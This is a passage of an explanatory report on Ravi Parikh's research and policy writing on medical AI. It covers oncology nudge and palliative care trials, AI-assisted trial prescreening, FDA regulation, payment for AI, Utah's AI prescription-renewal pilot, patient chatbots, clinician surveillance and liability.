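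This trial tested the separate parts better than the first one did, and it suggests that peer comparison adds little for high-risk patients once clinicians get text reminders. Even with every nudge, more than 80% of these patients had no documented conversation. Takvorian and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how much nudges can raise the rate, and that raising it further may take more expensive help, such as trained lay health workers.

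### Care and spending at the end of life

Serious illness conversations are supposed to bring care closer to what patients want. For the 2023 report of the first trial, researchers looked for signs of this in the records of 1,188 patients who died.

| Outcome among patients who died | Usual care | With nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic therapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
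| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Enrollment in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Average time in hospice | 23.9 days | 25.5 days |

Only the first outcome, the use of chemotherapy or checkpoint inhibitors (a type of immunotherapy) just before death, changed significantly. The size of that effect is uncertain. The odds of late treatment fell by about 30% in the raw figures but by 75% in the adjusted model. Only 24 patients in the usual-care group had such treatment, a small number for a model that also adjusts for clinic and period. Among high-risk patients, the group the text messages targeted, the rate went from 8.3% to 7.2%, a nonsignificant difference.

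*Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (Patel, Heintz and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2024) compared the cost of care over the last six months of life. Average spending was $377.96 a day in the intervention group and $449.92 in the usual-care group. After adjustment, the difference was $75.33 a day (95% confidence interval $14.23 to $136.42), or $13,747 for each patient who died. More than half of the saving came from systemic therapy, and some from office visits and other treatment such as radiation. Spending on hospital care, long-term care and hospice did not differ.

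Parikh told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the savings surprised him because they were much larger than the fall in late chemotherapy would suggest. He said some of the savings might have had other causes, such as COVID. The analysis included deaths up to December 2020, and patients who died later were more likely to be in the intervention group, so the pandemic did not affect the two groups equally. 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning algorithm demonstrates ability to appropriately identify cancer patients* also notes significant differences between the groups at the start.

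He still believed that the nudges explained much of the effect, partly because spending fell from $329.87 to $291.95 a day after a patient's first conversation. This is weak support because doctors often raise end-of-life wishes when treatment has stopped working, and spending on treatment would tend to fall then anyway. He also told LDI that savings appeared in the intervention group whether or not patients had a conversation. He suggested that the nudge might have influenced decisions without leading to a documented conversation, but the same pattern would appear if something else had lowered spending.

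Lower spending and less chemotherapy are improvements only if they match what patients want, and patients in the first trial were not asked about their quality of life or whether their care fit their goals. In the 2024 trial, 62% of the patients who answered the questionnaire said they were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. Some of them might still choose to stop chemotherapy after an honest talk about what it could do, but spending figures don't show which patients made that choice.

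### Default orders for palliative care in Tennessee

Clinicians who received the Penn nudges still had to start the conversation themselves, whereas Parikh's next large trial made referral to palliative care the default. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which ran at 15 Tennessee Oncology clinics between November 2022 and December 2023. It included 562 patients with advanced lung cancer or advanced cancers of the digestive system other than colorectal cancer.

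The algorithm was a points score that the researchers adapted from national palliative care guidelines, and it used no machine learning. It gave each patient weighted points for risk factors in the electronic health record. Patients needed one point to qualify if they had stage IV cancer and two if they had stage III. The software ran every Sunday, and research staff checked the charts of the patients it selected.

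The trial randomly assigned seven clinics to the default orders and eight to usual care. In the first group, the oncologist got a message explaining why the patient qualified. Oncologists could cancel the referral by replying, and were asked to give a reason. If the oncologist didn't cancel within 48 hours, a nurse coordinator called the patient, explained palliative care from a script and offered a visit. Oncologists in both groups could refer patients on their own, and for two years both groups had been receiving reports comparing their referral rates with their colleagues'.

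Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients in the default group had completed a palliative care visit (130 of 296), compared with 8% under usual care (22 of 266). Clinicians kept the referral for 265 of the 296 patients, and 166 of those patients agreed to a visit. The most common reason clinicians gave for opting out was that the patient's symptoms or general condition was not bad enough.

Most of the clinicians' resistance seems to have disappeared once agreeing required no work. But the default came with a nurse who called patients and booked visits, and the trial did not test the two separately. A clinic that installed the software without the phone calls might see a much smaller effect. Clinics would also need enough palliative care staff, although the extra load here was only about 100 patients over the whole trial.

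Of the patients who died within 24 weeks, 6 of 92 in the default group had systemic therapy in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 under usual care. This difference was borderline significant (P = 0.05), and a few patients more or fewer would have changed the result. It is more convincing because the Penn trial found a change in the same direction. Late hospice referral (less than three days before death) did not differ significantly (9 of 92 against 12 of 87). Parikh and colleagues suggest that defaults aimed at oncologists work best on decisions that oncologists control, such as ordering chemotherapy, while hospice timing also depends on local services and hospitals.

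Neither patients' quality of life nor their sense of being heard and understood improved. This is the most disappointing result, because earlier trials had found that early palliative care improves quality of life, but the data are too poor to rule out a real benefit. Only 78 patients completed a follow-up survey at 24 weeks. The researchers also surveyed only those patients in the default group who had received palliative care and compared them with a random subset of the usual-care group, which gives up much of the protection that randomization provides.

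Researchers did not ask patients for consent to take part in this trial or the Penn trials, although the Tennessee patients did consent to the surveys. The ethics boards waived consent on the grounds that the studies evaluated health system initiatives and posed minimal risk to clinicians and patients. That reasoning is easier to accept for the offer of a palliative care visit, which a patient can decline, than for Penn's model, which estimated patients' risk of death and prompted their doctors without anyone first asking the patients. Both approaches also appear to have changed how much chemotherapy people received, although patients and their oncologists still made those decisions.

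### Finding patients for clinical trials

Fewer than 10% of adults with cancer join a clinical trial, though most say they are willing. One obstacle is prescreening, in which research staff read long patient records to find people who may qualify. In a study published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, Parikh's team tested whether AI could help. The software, made by the California company Mendel.ai, picks out details such as tumor type, stage and biomarkers (measurable features of a tumor that can determine which drugs suit it) and shows the reader where in the record it found them.

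The study used hundreds of existing patient records to compare staff working alone, AI alone, and staff working with the AI. According to Parikh's own summary, in OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh*, staff with the AI were 76% accurate, compared with 71% for staff alone. AI alone did worse than staff alone, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*.

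The benefit varied by type of information. On biomarkers, accuracy was 91% with the AI and 81% without it. On performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily activities, staff did worse with the AI than without it. Parikh attributes such losses to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. He also saw the opposite error, in which staff distrusted the AI on some items where it was right and scored lower than it would have alone. He calls this confirmation bias. A hospital could switch the AI off for performance status, but it would first have to measure accuracy item by item, because the overall score doesn't show where staff do worse with the AI.

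Reviews took about 37 minutes per chart with or without the AI. Parikh says this is because staff spent less time searching and more time checking the AI's work. In 2024, Beaney reported interim results in Clinical Trials Arena that did show a time saving. Among the first 74 patients, the median review took 34.1 minutes with the AI and 43.9 minutes without it, while accuracy was nearly the same (78.7% against 76.7%). Mendel announced that its software made prescreening quicker and more accurate. The larger study confirmed the gain in accuracy but not in speed.

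Parikh estimates that a busy cancer center could screen 10 to 20 more patients a week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. The study did not test this estimate. Its staff worked on old records, so it led to no trial offers or enrollments. Any gain in enrollment from better prescreening would also depend on whether a suitable trial is open, the oncologist mentions it and the patient agrees.

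Mendel.ai paid for the study. Winship's article says the funder had no role in the study's design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. But one of the 17 authors is Wael Salloum, whom the investor SOSV lists on its page *Mendel* as the company's co-founder and chief science officer. If he held that position during the study, the statement can be strictly true only if he contributed in some other way, such as by supplying the software. Even then, it would give readers the wrong impression of how separate the company was from the research.

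Parikh's ties to Mendel seem to have grown during the project. ASCO's disclosures for the 2024 interim results list the company only as a funder of his research, but by May 2026 he also reported owning shares in it and advising it. The software saved no time, results were worse on performance status, and the AI working alone did worse than people. These unfavorable findings make slanted reporting less likely, but a test of the software by a team with no stake in the company would be more convincing.

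The way software displays its answers may also affect how often people accept wrong ones or reject right ones. A 2025 vignette experiment used written cases to examine how the presentation of AI outputs affects physicians. Vignettes let researchers give every physician the same case and change only the display, which is difficult in a working clinic. But physicians may respond differently when they are short of time and a patient's care depends on the decision.

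## Arguments about regulation, payment and responsibility

In his policy writing, Parikh argues that regulators and insurers should judge medical AI by what it does for patients. He wrote most of it with others, including health economists and law professors. Each article gives the shared view of everyone who signed it, but individual authors sometimes emphasize different points in interviews.

### Five standards for predictive algorithms

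Parikh, Ziad Obermeyer and Amol Navathe published "Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine" in *Science* in February 2019, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was authorizing algorithms through its existing process for new medical devices. Navathe said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Man vs. Machine* that an algorithm can correctly identify something abnormal without changing what happens to the patient, and that the FDA had not really taken this into account. He and Parikh wanted algorithms to meet the same standards as drugs.

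The article proposed five standards, according to Axios' *Scientists call for rules on evaluating predictive AI in medicine* (2019):

- meaningful endpoints, so that the FDA checks for a benefit that matters to patients, such as longer survival or fewer misdiagnoses;
- appropriate benchmarks, such as the comparison with neuroradiologists for Viz.ai's stroke software, which detected strokes on brain scans faster than they did;
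- clear definitions of the data an algorithm uses, so that it works the same way in different hospitals, and training data from a broad range of patients;
- guidance on which interventions should follow from the algorithm's findings;
- rigorous audits after authorization, which could reveal, for example, that an algorithm in wide use is biased against some groups.

For the audits, they suggested a system like the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors drugs and devices already on the market. Audits are especially important for AI because the data behind its predictions change over time, as Medical Xpress' *Health policy analysts call for more stringent rules for AI medical applications* (2019) reported. Parikh's later studies of performance drift support this.

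Navathe gave Wharton an example of why the benchmark matters. An algorithm might predict sepsis largely because the doctor has already ordered antibiotics and blood cultures. It would look accurate on past records but give the doctor no new information, so a fair test has to compare the algorithm with what the doctor already knows.

Drug-style trials could slow useful software, so Navathe proposed applying trial standards only after the early stages of development. He argued that applying them sooner would stifle innovation. Once a tool was in use, hospitals would have to help monitor it, because much of the data would never reach the FDA.

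Obermeyer has since put more weight on prediction itself. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Obermeyer (2025) criticized regulators' reviews of health AI as lengthy and opaque, and urged the FDA to focus on how well AI systems predict outcomes in representative data they have not seen. Such tests are cheaper than trials and make products easy to compare, but they can't show whether a prediction changes anyone's care. Penn needed a randomized trial to find that out. Parikh and Navathe did not sign the testimony.

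### What US rules require now

A company usually needs the FDA's authorization to sell AI as a medical device. The agency had authorized almost 1,000 AI devices by January 2025, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025).

Current rules cover how developers may update a learning system, what they must document and tell users, basic clinical evaluation, and monitoring after sale. But as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), the rules don't require prospective, preregistered trials that show better outcomes for patients. The researchers searched a trial registry and published research for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only three of the 1,357 devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% were linked to registered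 prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). Such a search misses tests that companies never registered or published, but even if it missed many, most devices would still lack this evidence. In practice, then, the FDA has not adopted the meaningful endpoints called for in the 2019 article.

Regulators have done more about updates. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) described a regulator's basic choice as either authorizing only the version it reviewed or allowing the algorithm to keep learning. FDA guidance from December 2024 takes a middle course. A company describes its planned changes in advance, and the agency reviews the plan along with the device.

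In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2025) proposes limiting AI-specific monitoring to devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, rather than auditing every product. This would save effort, but the harm is not always obvious in advance. A model that only sends reminders looks safe, but patients can lose out when it fails to flag them, as happened at Penn during the pandemic.

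In the Emory University interview, Parikh named two concerns besides the shortage of prospective trials. One is that many models are "black boxes", and clinicians may distrust a model whose workings they can't follow. For this reason, his lab often uses simpler models, such as the points score in the Tennessee trial, though Penn's mortality model is far more complex.

He is also concerned about AI's unequal performance among groups often left out of training data. His lab tries to include a mix of patients and to develop ways to correct unequal performance. The Paragon Health Institute, which favors autonomous medical AI, accepts that the problem is real. Its *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that a device can do well in testing and fail on patients whose images differ from its training data. The institute proposes a voluntary tool that would compare each patient's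 image with the training data before the device is used.

### Paying for AI

Payment affects how often hospitals use the tools that regulators allow. In *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), Parikh and Lorens Helmchen, who works on health policy at George Washington University, examined Medicare's first payments for AI, which began in late 2020. They listed eight AI devices as reimbursed by Medicare, although three were still candidates.

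Medicare paid for each use of certain AI tools, either through billing codes, mostly in outpatient care, or by adding money to a hospital's fixed payment for an illness. For Viz.ai's stroke software, it added up to $1,040 per stroke.

Parikh and Helmchen argue that paying per use suits AI badly. Software can run on many more patients at little extra cost, and it can do so automatically, without a clinician deciding that a patient needs it. In their account, payment may encourage overuse when:

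payment per use > value of the net medical benefit to the patient + value of the clinician's productivity gain

Falling costs make this worse. Suppose Medicare pays a hospital $50 each time it runs a tool that costs $40 to run, so the hospital makes $10. If cheaper computing cuts the cost to $5 and the fee stays the same, the hospital makes $45 and has more reason to run the tool on patients who are unlikely to benefit. The extra use could lead to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

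They had no direct evidence that AI was being overused and said it might take years to know. They based their argument on other technologies, such as imaging, where lower fees have been associated with less unnecessary use. They also warned that paying too little could keep hospitals from adopting tools that would save money later.

They describe five alternatives, which payers could combine:

| Payment option | Model or example | Incentive it creates |
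|---|---|---|
| No separate payment for AI | Device makers that give rebates for poor results or share a hospital's savings | Hospitals buy only tools that save money or bring in revenue |
| Payment for outcomes | A UK scheme that holds back 2.5% of hospital payment until agreed outcomes are met | Hospitals use tools that improve results, such as faster stroke treatment |
| Advance market commitment | A prize for the first tool that solves a set problem, with its code made public | Developers work on problems that payers consider important |
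| Time-limited extra payment | Medicare's two- to three-year payments for some new kidney drugs | Hospitals try new tools early, while Medicare collects data for a standard rate |
| Higher payment for tools that work across hospitals and patient groups | Bonuses based on testing before sale | Developers use broader data and reduce bias |

Each option has drawbacks. With no separate payment, a hospital may not adopt a tool that shortens patients' waits but saves the hospital no money. A prize rewards a tool for meeting the requirements once, whether or not it keeps working. Bonuses based on testing before sale have the same weakness, because a model's accuracy can change after a hospital starts using it.

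Payment for outcomes comes closest to the 2019 standards, but the choice of outcome matters. In the Tennessee trial, default orders led to many more palliative care visits without a measured improvement in quality of life. An insurer would have paid for that result if it rewarded visits, but not if it rewarded quality of life.

### A bill to let AI prescribe

In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would let an AI system prescribe drugs if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill does not specify which drugs AI could prescribe or in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the decision, according to *A Bill That Could Let AI Prescribe Drugs* (2025), from Schweikert's office.

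Parikh told Medscape that the bill referred to AI technology "that doesn't exist yet" (Stewart, 2025, *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*). Schweikert took the opposite view, saying, "It's here." In MedPage Today's *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston hospital, agreed with Parikh that the technology was far from ready but said it was advancing very quickly.

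Parikh's remark was soon out of date because Utah had an AI system renewing prescriptions within a year. Renewing a drug that a clinician has already chosen is much easier than diagnosing a patient and choosing one, so the pilot does not show that Schweikert was right about prescribing in general. The bill had no cosponsors and had not left committee by April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*.

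### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's 12-month AI prescribing pilot started in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Software from the company Doctronic checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals to a pharmacy, Fortune (2026) reported. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

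The software refers uncertain cases to doctors and does not handle pain drugs, ADHD drugs or injections. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, after which the software can renew drugs in that class on its own. Each renewal costs the patient $4.

Parikh criticized the program in an April 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article with two law professors, Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois and I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard. They accept that autonomous renewal "may offer benefits in narrowly defined clinical contexts", according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. They raise medical objections about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change fast,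 according to excerpts in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. A doctor may notice early signs of toxicity or failing organs that call for a new dose. Renewals with no end date could also take away the chance for a doctor and patient to discuss stopping a drug.

They also doubt that renewal software addresses the main problem. The state wants more patients to keep taking their medicines, but people also stop because of cost, side effects, complicated regimens or poor understanding of their treatment.

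They object that the software is probably a medical device, which would normally need FDA review, and that federal law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law". Dispensing a drug without such a prescription counts as misbranding, which can bring civil or criminal penalties. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, Gerke said that the pilot might be breaking federal law and that the FDA had so far taken no enforcement action.

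Parikh's own public comment was milder. He said in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* that AI may streamline some routine care, but health decisions still need attention to the patient's context, safety and accountability.

### The case for autonomous care

Supporters of autonomous AI point to the cost and scarcity of doctors. The United States spent 17.3% of its national output on health care in 2022, nearly three times the share in 1970, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI*. The institute argues that AI may save patients little if it only helps doctors, because insurers set payment rates in advance and doctors have no reason to ask for less. Parikh and Helmchen make a similar point about fees that stay fixed while costs fall. Supporters argue that AI that replaces a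 visit removes the clinician's fee, can serve more patients at little extra cost and could compete across state lines.

The institute would not require a clinician's involvement if an AI system is at least as accurate as the average clinician, adds no health risk and gives results that patients can understand and act on without a doctor.

In the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes prescription renewals as repetitive work that slows clinics down. It hopes its pilot of AI-driven renewals will lighten workloads, reduce gaps in treatment and improve access. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, took a more favorable view of the pilot than Parikh's group did, citing the shortage of clinicians, the cost of visits and the pilot's safeguards. But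 she also saw the loss of renewal visits as a drawback because they give doctors a chance to offer preventive care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

The objection about adherence is fairly weak against this case. Software can't address every reason people stop taking a drug, but it only has to address some of them, and Parikh and his co-authors themselves cite automated refill programs that raised adherence. The legal objection is serious for Doctronic but has little bearing on whether the software is safe. Congress could remove part of that objection by passing Schweikert's bill.

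The objection about changing health is stronger. It depends on what patient information the software has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to a patient's existing health record as a condition of the pilot. The office compared the advantages of such access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. This is the right comparison under Parikh's 2019 standards. A busy clinic may renew a prescription without a full examination, so the benchmark should be ordinary renewals rather than an ideal visit.

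Early results do not settle the question. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The doctors therefore disagreed with about 9% of the recommended renewals, or 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09). Without a doctor's review, the software might have sent those renewals to a pharmacy. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, and two doctors would not always agree with each other. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations, though the state has begun an independent review.

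Agreement with doctors also doesn't show how patients fare. A trial that randomly assigned patients to AI or ordinary renewal could compare missed doses, drug reactions and hospital visits, which would test both the state's hopes and Parikh's concerns. The physicians and other clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the program blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions* (2026).

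Parikh does not oppose autonomous AI in principle. In 2019, he told Knowledge at Wharton that presenting AI as a replacement for doctors could turn people against it before it had shown its benefits. By the time of the Emory interview, he expected much more of autonomous agents and wanted them tested in trials. If such agents prove better than doctors at a task, requiring a doctor's approval could make care worse, particularly if the doctor overrules correct answers.

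### Patients' records in chatbots

Patients can also use AI without going through a clinician, insurer or state program. In January 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for health questions and invited users to upload their medical records. In the *JAMA* viewpoint *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*, Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026) discuss the benefits of sharing records this way and the risks to privacy, fair treatment and equal health care.

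Cohen explained in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT* that HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers hospitals and doctors' offices but usually not chatbot companies. A patient who uploads a record therefore depends largely on the company's terms of service, which can change.

He also compared an upload with a referral. A doctor who sends a patient with a breast mass to a surgeon includes the scans and relevant history, not a psychiatric record from ten years ago. This protects privacy and helps the surgeon focus, whereas uploading the full record does neither. A full upload can also pass on prejudice in the record, such as a note that describes a Black patient in severe pain from sickle cell disease as "drug-seeking". A chatbot may repeat bias that an experienced clinician may recognize.

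Cohen sees benefits in advice available at any hour, since care is expensive and appointments are often slow to get. He said chatbots' medical performance keeps improving but knew of no studies of advice based on a patient's entire uploaded record. He would rather see AI assist doctors than replace them. His suggestion that patients consider sharing less makes sense for privacy, but patients may not know which old test results matter, and leaving one out could make the advice worse. Parikh may not share all of Cohen's views.

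### Monitoring clinicians

In *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025), Cohen, Ifeoma Ajunwa and Parikh had already warned that hospitals could monitor clinicians with AI that was meant to help them. Their main example is the AI scribe, which listens to a visit and writes the note. An employer could use the recordings to find doctors who depart from guidelines or spend "too long" talking with patients. It could also turn these findings into scores that affect pay.

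Software that handles patients' online messages could also track how quickly doctors reply, their tone and their diagnostic reasoning, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance* (2025).

Most of these uses are hypothetical, though the authors note that employers have already ended the contracts of physicians who missed targets for visit times. The concern also applies to Parikh's own methods. Penn's weekly peer comparisons were meant to improve care, but a hospital could use the same counts to discipline doctors or set their pay. The audits Parikh supports create a similar problem, because checking whether an algorithm helps patients often means recording what clinicians did with its advice. A hospital could reduce the risk by keeping audit data out of personnel decisions.

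### Who answers for harm

Parikh has written little on legal liability itself. None of the selected publications that Parikh lists on his website has a title on the subject. His articles mostly deal with preventing harm or with who bears the financial risk of a tool that doesn't work:

- The 2019 *Science* article would have the FDA check for benefit before a tool is sold and audit it afterward.
- Parikh and Helmchen describe contracts under which a manufacturer gives money back if results are poor. These would compensate the hospital, not an injured patient.
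- The Utah article raises possible penalties for breaking federal drug law, which is a separate matter from paying a patient whom a wrong renewal has harmed.
- On chatbots, Cohen told Harvard Law Today that fraud law, contract law or state privacy laws might apply when a company misuses a patient's data.
- The article on surveillance is about employers' power over clinicians, and the harm it describes falls on the clinicians.

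Schweikert's bill would change who may lawfully prescribe but would not settle who pays for a mistake. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract, which is different from protecting it against a patient's lawsuit. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the software to the same standard as a physician. Insurance may compensate an injured patient, but someone still has to decide whether the software made an error that a careful doctor would have avoided. Mello has called for a clear accountability framework.

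McNair and Price (2019) explain in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* that clinical AI may create liability under state tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Courts could then have to divide responsibility among the doctor who followed the software, the hospital that installed it and the company that made it. Parikh has not set out how he would divide it.
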